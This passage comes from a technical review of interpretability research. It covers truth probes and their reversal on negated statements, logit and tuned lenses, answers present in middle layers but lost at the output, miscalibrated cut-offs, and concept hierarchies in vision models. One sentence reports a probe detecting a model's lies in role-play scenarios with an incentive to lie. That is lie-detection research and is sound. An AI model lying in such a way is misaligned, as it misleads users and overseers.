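| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Half of the statements in each task are true. The researchers trained each probe on 70% of one task's statements and tested it on the remaining 30% and on the other tasks at the same layer. The detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

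From layer 4 onwards, the F0 probe separates true from false plain statements almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC on the negated statements of F1 is close to 0, which means it almost always ranks false statements above true ones. These layers therefore contain the information needed to separate true from false negated statements, even though the probe's ranking is reversed. In the middle layers, the probe ranks negated statements well.

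Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba. At layer 14, about halfway through the network, a direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The reversal therefore seems to persist deeper into some models than others.

### Truth times polarity

In a small example of how this can happen, truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and polarity is +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for a statement with it.

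| Statement | Truth | Polarity | Truth × polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a layer encodes only the product in the last column. A probe trained on the first two statements separates true from false perfectly, because the product equals truth whenever polarity is +1. On the last two statements, the same probe scores the false one higher, so its AUROC is 0.

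Real layers can carry both the product and truth itself. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximate the activation a of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements on the same topic, τ is truth and p is polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. When Bürger and colleagues classified statements by t_P alone, they got nearly all the negated ones wrong.

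A probe that learns only from plain statements cannot tell the two directions apart, because p is always +1. It finds roughly their sum, t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, however, true and false differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe transfers depends on how far these two vectors agree:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer, the result is positive and the probe ranks negated statements correctly. If the two are equally long, the result is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the result is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards. For example, if t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), the probe's direction is (1, 2). After subtracting the average, a true negated statement has activation (1, −2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a false one has activation (−1, 2) and scores +3.

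Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explains about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explains about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explains more. If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths, the formula gives a negative result at layer 7, zero at layer 12 and a positive result at layer 16. This fits the reversal and its disappearance.

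Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of this in plots of Llama-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in opposite directions for plain and negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. Bürger and colleagues examined Llama-3-8B at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional structure found at that layer is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. The measurements support this claim, at least for this model.

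They also write that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading. All F0 statements have the same polarity, so a probe for polarity alone would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on them. The early probes must capture the product of truth and polarity.

### One concept or two?

As with the striped deckchair, the two probes may be tracking different properties. The product equals the truth value of the sentence with its "not" removed. For "Paris is not in Australia", the early probe outputs "false", which is correct for "Paris is in Australia", while the later probe outputs "true", which is correct for the whole sentence. On this interpretation, neither layer is wrong, because the layers represent two concepts that researchers have given the same label.

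Vicidomini's results fit this interpretation, because both readings can be found in the same layer. In the small Qwen model, the direction from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.079 on negated statements, while the general direction had an AUROC of 0.954. If both directions represented the truth of the sentence, that layer would represent nearly every negated statement as both true and false.

The early direction could also represent something simpler than the truth of the sentence without its "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association", since Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". Another possibility is the probability of the text, since "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". In the largest Llama 2 model, the probability of a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for plain statements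 about cities, but at −0.63 for negated ones. If the early direction represented any of these things, its relationship to truth would reverse for negated statements.

A reversal can occur without any representation of facts. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on the wording of statements, not on a model's activations. After training on statements of the form "x is larger than y", the classifier got every "x is smaller than y" statement wrong. It had presumably learned that statements with a high first number are more likely to be true. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's probes were 7% accurate in Llama-2-13B and 55% accurate in Llama-2-70B. But wording alone predicts truth barely better than chance in most of the other datasets, so the reversal for cities probably involves knowledge of geography.

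Even if an early layer registers the "not" as well as the product of truth and polarity, a linear probe cannot recover truth from those two signs alone. Truth equals the product multiplied by polarity, so it is +1 when the two signs match and −1 when they differ. Whatever weights the probe uses, its scores for the two true cases add up to the same total as its scores for the two false cases. It therefore cannot place both true cases above its cut-off and both false cases below it. The network first has to combine the signs in a nonlinear step.

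Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, provide evidence for such a delay. They had models complete phrases such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4, they could detect the "not" almost perfectly in the activation at the end of the negated phrase. The important step came around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, in attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Its output often promoted words for the negated meaning, such as "solid" for "not gas", and disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated phrases. Layer 14 is close to the depth at which the truth probes stop reversing, but completing a phrase is a different task from judging a statement.

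Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested the multiplication of signs more directly. Their prompts contain assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model must classify the claim as true, false or impossible to determine. They propose that the model checks whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event, then multiplies their polarities. A product of +1 means the claim is true, and −1 means it is false.

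To test this, they replaced part of one prompt's activation with the corresponding part from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For each variable, they report the success rate in the hardest test condition. Replacing the part for the claim's own polarity at the end of the claim gave the predicted answer 77% of the time in Phi-4 Mini and 88% in Qwen3-8B. At the point where the model was about to answer, the rates were 52% and 13%. For the product of the two polarities, the rates were above 99% at both points.

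These results make it more plausible that models hold separate signs and later combine them. They don't show what the early truth probes detect, because the prompts supplied the facts that the models would otherwise have had to recall. Doan and colleagues also could not distinguish the product of the signs from a general decision between "true" and "false".

One could still describe the early reading as an initial estimate of whether the whole sentence is true, which later layers correct. The layers would then conflict over one concept. A researcher could help decide between the two descriptions by moving the layer 7 activation of "Paris is not in Australia" towards the "true" end of the early direction. This should make the model more likely to label the sentence true if the direction represents the truth of the whole sentence, but less likely if it represents the truth of "Paris is in Australia",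 because later layers would still apply the "not". Poulis and colleagues trained probes but did not intervene on the activations.

### Truths that take longer to compute

Early and late layers can differ without a reversal. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes for F0 to F3 became nearly perfect in early to middle layers, while those for longer counts and arithmetic improved much later. At layer 12, the probe for single arithmetic operations had an AUROC of only about 0.65, so there was little signal yet for later layers to reverse.

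Counting remained difficult even late in the network. At layer 25, the probe for counting over five cities had an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe trained on two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. Most of the decline appeared when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, a model can just check whether both are in the named country, so the difficulty may be in keeping a count. However, the harder statements are also longer, which may explain part of the difference.

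Truth directions also depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues added an instruction to each statement, with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the truth directions with the instruction were almost perpendicular to those without it. But the instruction helped some probes transfer between tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on two arithmetic operations transferred weakly to the factual tasks F0 to F2 without the instruction, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on those tasks with it.

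The directions found with and without the instruction may represent different things. Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question left the directions close to those found without any instruction. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." changed the directions less than a real instruction did, and transfer was similar to that without an instruction. A plausible explanation is that the activation after "Answer:" partly encodes the reply the model is about to give, as well as whether the statement is true.

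### How much of the truth direction is shared?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that capable models develop a consistent truth direction. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements on the same topics. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

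Bao and colleagues set a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5, and tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity-dependent directions to be equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. With that balance, some topics should score above 0.5 and others below it. A failure at layer 12 may therefore only mean that the reversal had not yet ended. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to weaker models lacking a consistent truth direction, but in Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw the directions for plain and negated statements align in later layers.

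There is still good evidence for a partly shared direction. Probes that Bao and colleagues trained on simple plain and negated statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to questions. For trivia questions, keeping only the answers that a probe classified as true raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for true statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so training the probes could not alone have produced the direction.

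Bürger and colleagues also tested their general direction on role-playing scenarios in which a model had an incentive to lie. A classifier based on this direction distinguished clear lies from clear truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. In the larger Qwen3-32B, *Social Priors* (2026) found that a general direction fitted by the same method perfectly separated true from false among both plain and negated statements.

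*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. Probes trained on one kind often worked poorly on another, but training on all five together produced a direction that worked across them. The paper concludes that general and specialised truth directions coexist. Intervening on the specialised directions changed the models' behaviour more effectively, so a direction that works as a probe for every kind of truth is not necessarily the one that most affects behaviour.

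## If a middle layer holds the right answer and the output is wrong, what went wrong?

Researchers sometimes find the right answer in a middle layer of a model that outputs a wrong one. Later layers may have lost or overridden the right answer, or it may have reached the output but scored lower than another candidate in the final comparison. The researchers may also have misread the middle layer, which never held the answer. In the most carefully measured case, a small model that answers "yes" to every question, most of the error comes from the final comparison, and correcting one number raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. It is less clear how far this explanation applies to larger models and open-ended questions.

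### Decoding a middle layer as if it were the last

A language model turns its last activation into words with the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the matrix by the activation gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this last step to the activation h_ℓ of a middle layer:

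logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before its last step. The result shows which token the model would output if it stopped at layer ℓ. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, and the token C might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reach first place at the last layer.

A strange result from the logit lens may come from the lens rather than the model. The final activation is h_ℓ plus the updates from all later layers, and the lens leaves those updates out. If they are usually large, the last step, which converts the activation into token predictions, receives an activation unlike any it normally processes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lens systematically favoured some tokens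 over others in GPT-Neo, an older open model. In BLOOM and a small version of OPT, the lens's top token at more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

Layers may also store the same information in different coordinates. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when the first coordinate of its last activation is larger than the second, but layer 10 represents "yes" with a larger second coordinate. An activation of (1, 3) at layer 10 then means "yes", but the logit lens decodes it as "no", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that later layers changed the answer.

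Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both problems by learning a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix converts the coordinates. In the example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), which removes the apparent conflict.

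The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it could hide a disagreement between a middle layer and that output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), critics found that it tends to skip to the final answer on problems with unstated intermediate steps. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at the middle layer would affect the output.

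Even a coding error can look like a conflict. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the work normalised the last activation twice. Decoding that activation gave the model's own top token in only 16% to 88% of test cases, depending on the model. After the correction, the rate was 96% to 100%.

Belrose and colleagues gave models a few worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question, and used the tuned lens to decode an answer at each layer. In three models, the accuracy of the decoded answers on one task peaked at about 40% to 45% at an early layer and fell to chance at the last one. If the lens had been predicting the model's final output, the early layers would have looked as inaccurate as the output, so the later layers probably did make the answers worse.

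### How an answer settles

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tracked answers through the layers of four models without decoding them into words. The models answered 2,256 factual questions, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?", with 62 recurring answers. For each answer and layer, Rana computed a centroid, the average activation of the training questions to which the model gave that answer. Rana then checked how often the activations for questions about other people, places and films were closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

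The answer became readable quite suddenly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of activations nearest the centroid for the model's answer rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and later reached 94%. The other models had a similar jump, at depths between 62% and 71% of the network. When Rana shuffled the answers between questions, the share was only 6% to 8%.

To test whether later layers use these positions, Rana moved the activations of wrongly answered questions:

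h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

The two centroids are those of the right answer and the answer the model gave. Late in the network, moves between them corrected 83% to 97% of the errors, while random moves of the same length corrected 2% to 4%. Rana acknowledges that a late move may simply write the answer into the output. But before the jump, the moves corrected at most 1% of errors, and in the smallest model, making them much larger barely helped.

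These results suggest that when a model gives a wrong factual answer, the error is usually present well before the last step. Late in the network, centroids built from the model's own answers identified the answer it gave in 86% to 94% of cases. When Rana built them from the true answers instead, they identified the true answer in only 61% to 75% of cases. So when a model wrongly answers "Chile", its representation of the question is usually already grouped with those of other questions it answers with "Chile".

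However, the right answer often ranks near the top. In the three larger models, 52% to 60% of wrong answers were near misses, where the model chose correctly when Rana offered four options. For a typical near miss, the right answer's centroid was the nearest or second nearest at the layer of the jump. The right answer's rank in the final output scores separated near misses from other errors about as well as this centroid rank did, so this information was still present at the output.

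### The right causal direction and the wrong "yes"

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a much larger gap between activations and answers. They asked yes-or-no questions about short texts that contradict common sense, such as one stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe on questions whose texts agree with common sense and tested it on 80 whose texts do not. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer supported by the text at least 96.9% of the time. The models themselves answered the same questions correctly only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. A ninth model showed the same pattern.

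The probe's result is less reliable than these figures suggest. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its labels partly coincide with the question's format, so the probe may have learned the format as well as the causal direction. A probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% accuracy when they tested it on others.

Ding and Zhang's stricter test used six families of questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model were both right on every question. The model answered "yes" to all 24 questions in each of the two families with a direct cause, and to none in the other four. These results show no gap between the probe and the model's answers, although Ding and Zhang present them as evidence that the gap survives the control. The results show that the model can both represent and report causal direction, at least in questions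 built from these templates.

Changing the question gives better evidence that the models had the relevant information. Qwen2.5-7B was right only 26.3% of the time when it had to say whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between two arrows, labelled A and B, pointing in opposite directions between the two things. Answering with a letter does not by itself explain the improvement, because accuracy stayed below 40% when A stood for "yes" and B for "no".

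### One cut-off in the wrong place

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared Qwen3-0.6B's answers with a probe of its internal representations. They gave the model the premises of a logical argument and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added or removed "not". The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe trained on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested on the remaining one distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

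Between these two results lies the logit margin, the difference between the model's output scores for two candidate answers:

m = score("yes") − score("no") = (w_yes − w_no) · h

Here h is the final normalised activation, and w_yes and w_no are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. If the model has to choose between these tokens, it answers "yes" whenever m is above zero, so its last step is a linear probe with a fixed direction and a cut-off of zero.

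In this invented example, the margins rank most conclusions correctly but all lie above zero:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with a cut-off of 0 | Answer with a cut-off of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Valid | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Invalid | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Valid | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Invalid | 2.6 | Yes | No |
| Invalid | 2.2 | Yes | No |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid–invalid pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. But with the normal cut-off, the model judges only three of the six conclusions correctly. Raising the cut-off to 2.7 makes five of the judgments correct without changing the ranking. The average margin is 2.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so the average is about 6.5 standard deviations above the normal cut-off.

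Qwen3-0.6B behaved similarly. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.887, but its average value was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cut-off using 29 of the 30 argument structures and applied it to the remaining one. Repeating this for each structure raised accuracy to 81.0%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well.

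Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have shifted the margins much more than they improved the ranking.

The offset also explained much of the effect of wording. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Across the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. AUROC varied much less than accuracy.

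The probe detected something besides logical validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on activations for the conclusions alone, it still had an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sound less plausible. But for conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. So the model did compare these conclusions with the premises, but the overall AUROC of 0.964 overstates how much reasoning the probe detects.

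### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for answers that carry no information about the truth. Measuring the AUROC of both the final margin and a probe can separate them:

| Explanation | Final margin | Probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration: the ranking is good, but the cut-off is in the wrong place | High | Usually high | A different cut-off |
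| Misalignment: the model has computed the verdict, but the output direction misses it | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absence: researchers can find no verdict to recover | Low | Low | Neither |

Real models can have more than one of these faults. In Qwen3-0.6B, miscalibration accounted for most of the gap, but the probe's AUROC was still 0.076 higher than the margin's, which suggests some misalignment. This difference shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

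The two larger models needed little recalibration when they had to choose between "yes" and "no". But when the 8-billion-parameter model could write anything, it gave 113 responses containing neither word, and its accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 94.3% for the forced choice. A model can therefore hold the right verdict, rank it correctly and place the cut-off correctly, but still fail to give a usable answer.

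Villuri and colleagues built a maze task to check that their method does not find hidden verdicts everywhere. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, and the model must judge whether a proposed final position is right. Every false position is the true endpoint of another route, so the position alone does not indicate whether it is right. A probe given only the proposed position performed at chance level, with an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

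Qwen3-0.6B again answered "yes" every time. For routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no correct verdict to recover. For two or three moves, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model had apparently solved some of these shorter problems, but the output direction captured less of the verdict than it had in the logic task, so a different cut-off could help only a little.

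Another failure fits none of the three explanations. When "B" meant that a conclusion followed and "A" meant that it did not, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The information was present but reversed, as it was with the early truth directions on negated sentences. Changing the cut-off cannot fix a reversed ranking, but a researcher who knew about the reversal could swap the labels.

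"Misalignment" also covers two cases in which a probe finds the verdict at a middle layer but the margin, which comes from the last layer, is uninformative. The last activation may still contain the verdict in a direction that doesn't affect the output, or later layers may have erased it. A second probe at the last layer would help separate these cases, but a low AUROC for a linear probe would not prove that the verdict is absent, since the model could encode it nonlinearly.

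### What the causal study leaves undecided

Ding and Zhang recorded the models' scores for "yes" and "no" but did not report how well the difference between them ranks the 80 questions, so their results cannot show which explanation applies. If the difference had an AUROC near 0.97, the models would be miscalibrated, and a different cut-off would fix most of the wrong answers. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the verdict was lost or missed before the final comparison. A value near 0 would mean that the ranking was reversed.

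The answers suggest that the cause differs between models. The right answer was "yes" for 38 of the 80 questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "yes" to all 80, and Mistral-7B to 95% of them, which is what a large offset would produce. But in one set of results, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "yes" to 42.5% of the questions and got only 37.5% of all 80 right. Its cut-off was not far to one side of the margins, so the ranking was probably poor and perhaps partly reversed.

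Ding and Zhang ran two other related checks, but neither fills this gap. They applied the logit lens to middle layers and found that its answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for "yes" and "no" questions) of only 50.0% to 58.3%. This check used the model's own cut-off, so a layer that ranked the questions well but was miscalibrated could have produced the same result. They also tried to recalibrate Qwen2.5-7B on a related set of questions, but the fit collapsed because a single cut-off separated the calibration examples perfectly. That hints at a good ranking, but it does not show how well the margin ranks the original 80 questions.

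For 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly, they also replaced the model's activation with one from a question that agreed with common sense and that the model had answered correctly. This produced the right answer in 57% of cases, compared with 31% for activations from random questions. However, they replaced the activation after the last layer, at the position that produces the answer. Only the final readout remained, so the model must have given the other question's answer. The experiment shows that the readout can produce the needed word, but not that the original activation contained the right verdict.

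### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not say

A cut-off is easiest to correct when there are only two possible answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied open questions, such as which company made a particular vehicle. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some method of scoring answers, as

K = share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score

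A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on other questions. The external scores included the probability of generating an answer and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

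For "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", the candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, because the model strongly favoured "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

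On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

A single misplaced cut-off cannot explain this gap, because K depends only on the order of the answers' scores, and adding the same number to every score leaves that order unchanged. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and every other answer less than 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected all six answers, even though it ranked them perfectly. So Villuri and colleagues' claim that output scores already contain most hidden knowledge is well supported for their yes-or-no task, but it doesn't carry over to these results.

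However, the probe learned from labelled answers and the external scores did not, so some of its lead could come from learning what correct answers tend to look like. Villuri and colleagues found a clear case of this when they let models write conclusions freely. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they predicted whether a conclusion was correct from ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness. These features had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. The models often failed by writing fragments, so many errors were recognisable from the text alone. Gekhman and colleagues' short answers leave less room for such clues, and comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but neither completely rules out such clues.

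For open-ended answers, Ruscio and Thompson compared the output score of the right answer's first token with that of its strongest competitor. In a substantial share of the errors, three different methods could read the right token from the middle layers even though a competitor scored higher at the output. Ruscio and Thompson also raised the final activation's component along the right token's output direction to a level typical of successful answers. In most of the models, this gave the right token the highest score in most failures. The method requires knowing the right answer, so it is not a practical repair. It also left most of the full answers wrong, so the first token was often not the only problem.

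Common words have an advantage in this comparison, but removing the direction associated with word frequency rarely recovered the right answer. The missing support for that answer seems to be mostly specific to the question. Ruscio and Thompson found cases where one prompt format produced a fact and another failed, and they could transfer some of the support by copying late activations from the successful prompt to the failed one.

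Counting is a clearer case of late layers favouring a wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), probes could read the correct count of a repeated token throughout the network. In the three models that failed, the wrong answer became fixed only at 85% to 93% of the network's depth. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar failure when models count characters. Subtracting a constant from the score for "8" could help if the late layers raised that score by the same amount for every question, but no single correction would be enough if the amount depends on the question.

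Late layers also correct mistakes, so stopping at an earlier layer is not a general solution. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) weakened the contribution of the last 15% of layers, which exposed errors on questions where the middle layers had favoured a wrong answer. In a follow-up with everyday scenarios, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

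## Do a model's specific and general concepts agree?

A model's specific and general concepts often disagree. Some image models detect "school" without detecting "building", and others pick the right species of plant but the wrong family. Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure it. One network's score falls from 0.84 to 0.17 when researchers set a stricter cut-off for counting a concept as active, and some test questions have more than one defensible answer.

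### A demand that runs one way

Abstraction here means generality, not depth in the network. Every school is a building, so a model that detects a school in a photograph should also detect a building. The reverse doesn't hold, because the building may be a church. Hierarchical consistency measures how often a model meets this demand:

consistency = 1 − (detections of the specific concept without the general one) / (all detections of the specific concept)

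Suppose a model detects "school" in 100 photographs and fails to detect "building" in 30 of them. Its consistency is 1 − 30/100 = 0.70.

The score doesn't measure whether the detections are correct. A model that detects both a school and a building in a photograph of an empty beach is perfectly consistent, and so is one that detects every concept in every photograph. If the two detections were independent, the score would equal the share of photographs in which the model detects "building". A score of 0.70 is therefore no better than chance if that share is 70%, but well above chance if it is 5%.

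### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. It scores the image on many named concepts, then predicts the label from those scores alone. Users can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any wrong scores. In a common version, the scores come from a model like CLIP, and the score for "building" is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the word's vector. No constraint keeps this score consistent with the score for "school", and switching off "animal" does not change the score for "dog".

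*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces cosine similarity with a test of containment. It uses a model whose vectors lie in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which leaves room for the branches of a hierarchy. Each concept has a cone. General concepts lie near the centre and have wide cones, while specific ones lie further out and have narrow cones. The activation of a concept is

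a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

where φ is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, ω is the angle between the axis and the cone's edge, and η sets how far outside the cone an image may lie. If the cone for "school" lies inside the cone for "building", every image in the first is also in the second.

The table compares this method with an ordinary bottleneck based on cosine similarity. At each setting, both methods have the same average number of active concepts. The pairs of concepts come from WordNet, a database of relations between words. SUN397 contains photographs of scenes.

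| η | SUN397, ordinary | SUN397, hyperbolic | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The relative gain is about 30% at the loosest setting and more than 100% at the strictest.

These activations aren't always consistent, although the paper calls them consistent by construction. If they were, every hyperbolic score would be 1. According to the paper's own fit to 4,504 WordNet pairs, a general concept's cone typically has to be at least 55% wider to contain a more specific concept. For example, suppose η is 1.4, ω is 30° for "school" and 60° for "building", and an image lies 36° from the "school" axis and 90° from the "building" axis. "School" then has an activation of 1.4 − 36/30 = 0.2, while "building" gets 1.4 − 90/60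 = −0.1, which is below zero, so it stays off.

The gains may also overstate how well the method connects the two concepts. A wider cone contains more images, which raises consistency even for unrelated pairs. Even if both models have the same average number of active concepts, "building" may be active more often in one than in the other.

### When a limit silences the general concept

The hyperbolic columns use the same network and differ only in η, yet the SUN397 score falls from 0.84 to 0.17. Using cosine similarity on that network gives 0.44 instead of 0.84 at the loosest setting. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network fails to encode "building", because the concept may just have missed the cut-off. The method also removes roughly the most general fifth of its concepts, such as "object", before any test, so the scores don't cover them.

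A sparse autoencoder can fail to show a general concept because it is trained to keep few features active. It is a small network that rebuilds a model's activation from a few active features, with a training penalty on how many are active or how strongly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letters of words. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing the word "short" with both features at strength 1 gives a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing along their sum rebuilds the activation equally well with a strength of only √2 (about 1.41). Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

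Chanin and colleagues found this case in the language model Gemma 2 2B. A linear probe still detected the initial S in the model's activation for "short", although the autoencoder's main S feature was inactive. The feature for "short" carried that information, and removing its component along the S direction eliminated its effect on the model's spelling answer. They found this absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and found more in those with fewer active features. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives an example closer to schools and buildings, in which the feature for "Asia" becomes one for "Asia except India".

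The bottleneck models lose general concepts because a cut-off limits how many concepts can be active, not because features merge, but the same check would help in both cases. A researcher can train a separate probe for "building", without that limit, and apply it to the photographs where "building" seems to be missing.

### Training two levels together

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, try to train a model whose specific and general concepts agree. The model has two layers of concepts and two classifiers. One classifier uses general features, such as "has fur", to predict "dog", and the other uses more specific features to predict "Tibetan mastiff".

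They train the concept layers with a penalty on differences between two heat maps, which show the parts of the image that matter to each layer. This pushes both layers towards the same region, but it doesn't link any general concept to a specific one. For the classifiers, they add a semantic loss. A softmax turns the scores of both classifiers into one set of probabilities, and the loss is, apart from a constant,

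loss = −log p(true specific label) − log p(true general label)

This loss rewards correct predictions, although Xie and colleagues describe it as penalising mismatched ones. For a photograph of a golden retriever, the consistent predictions "tabby" and "cat" typically produce a higher loss than the inconsistent predictions "golden retriever" and "cat". Agreement presumably improves because classifiers that are right more often also agree more often. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a similar loss, combined with one for related classes at the same level, also reduced inconsistency in vision-language models.

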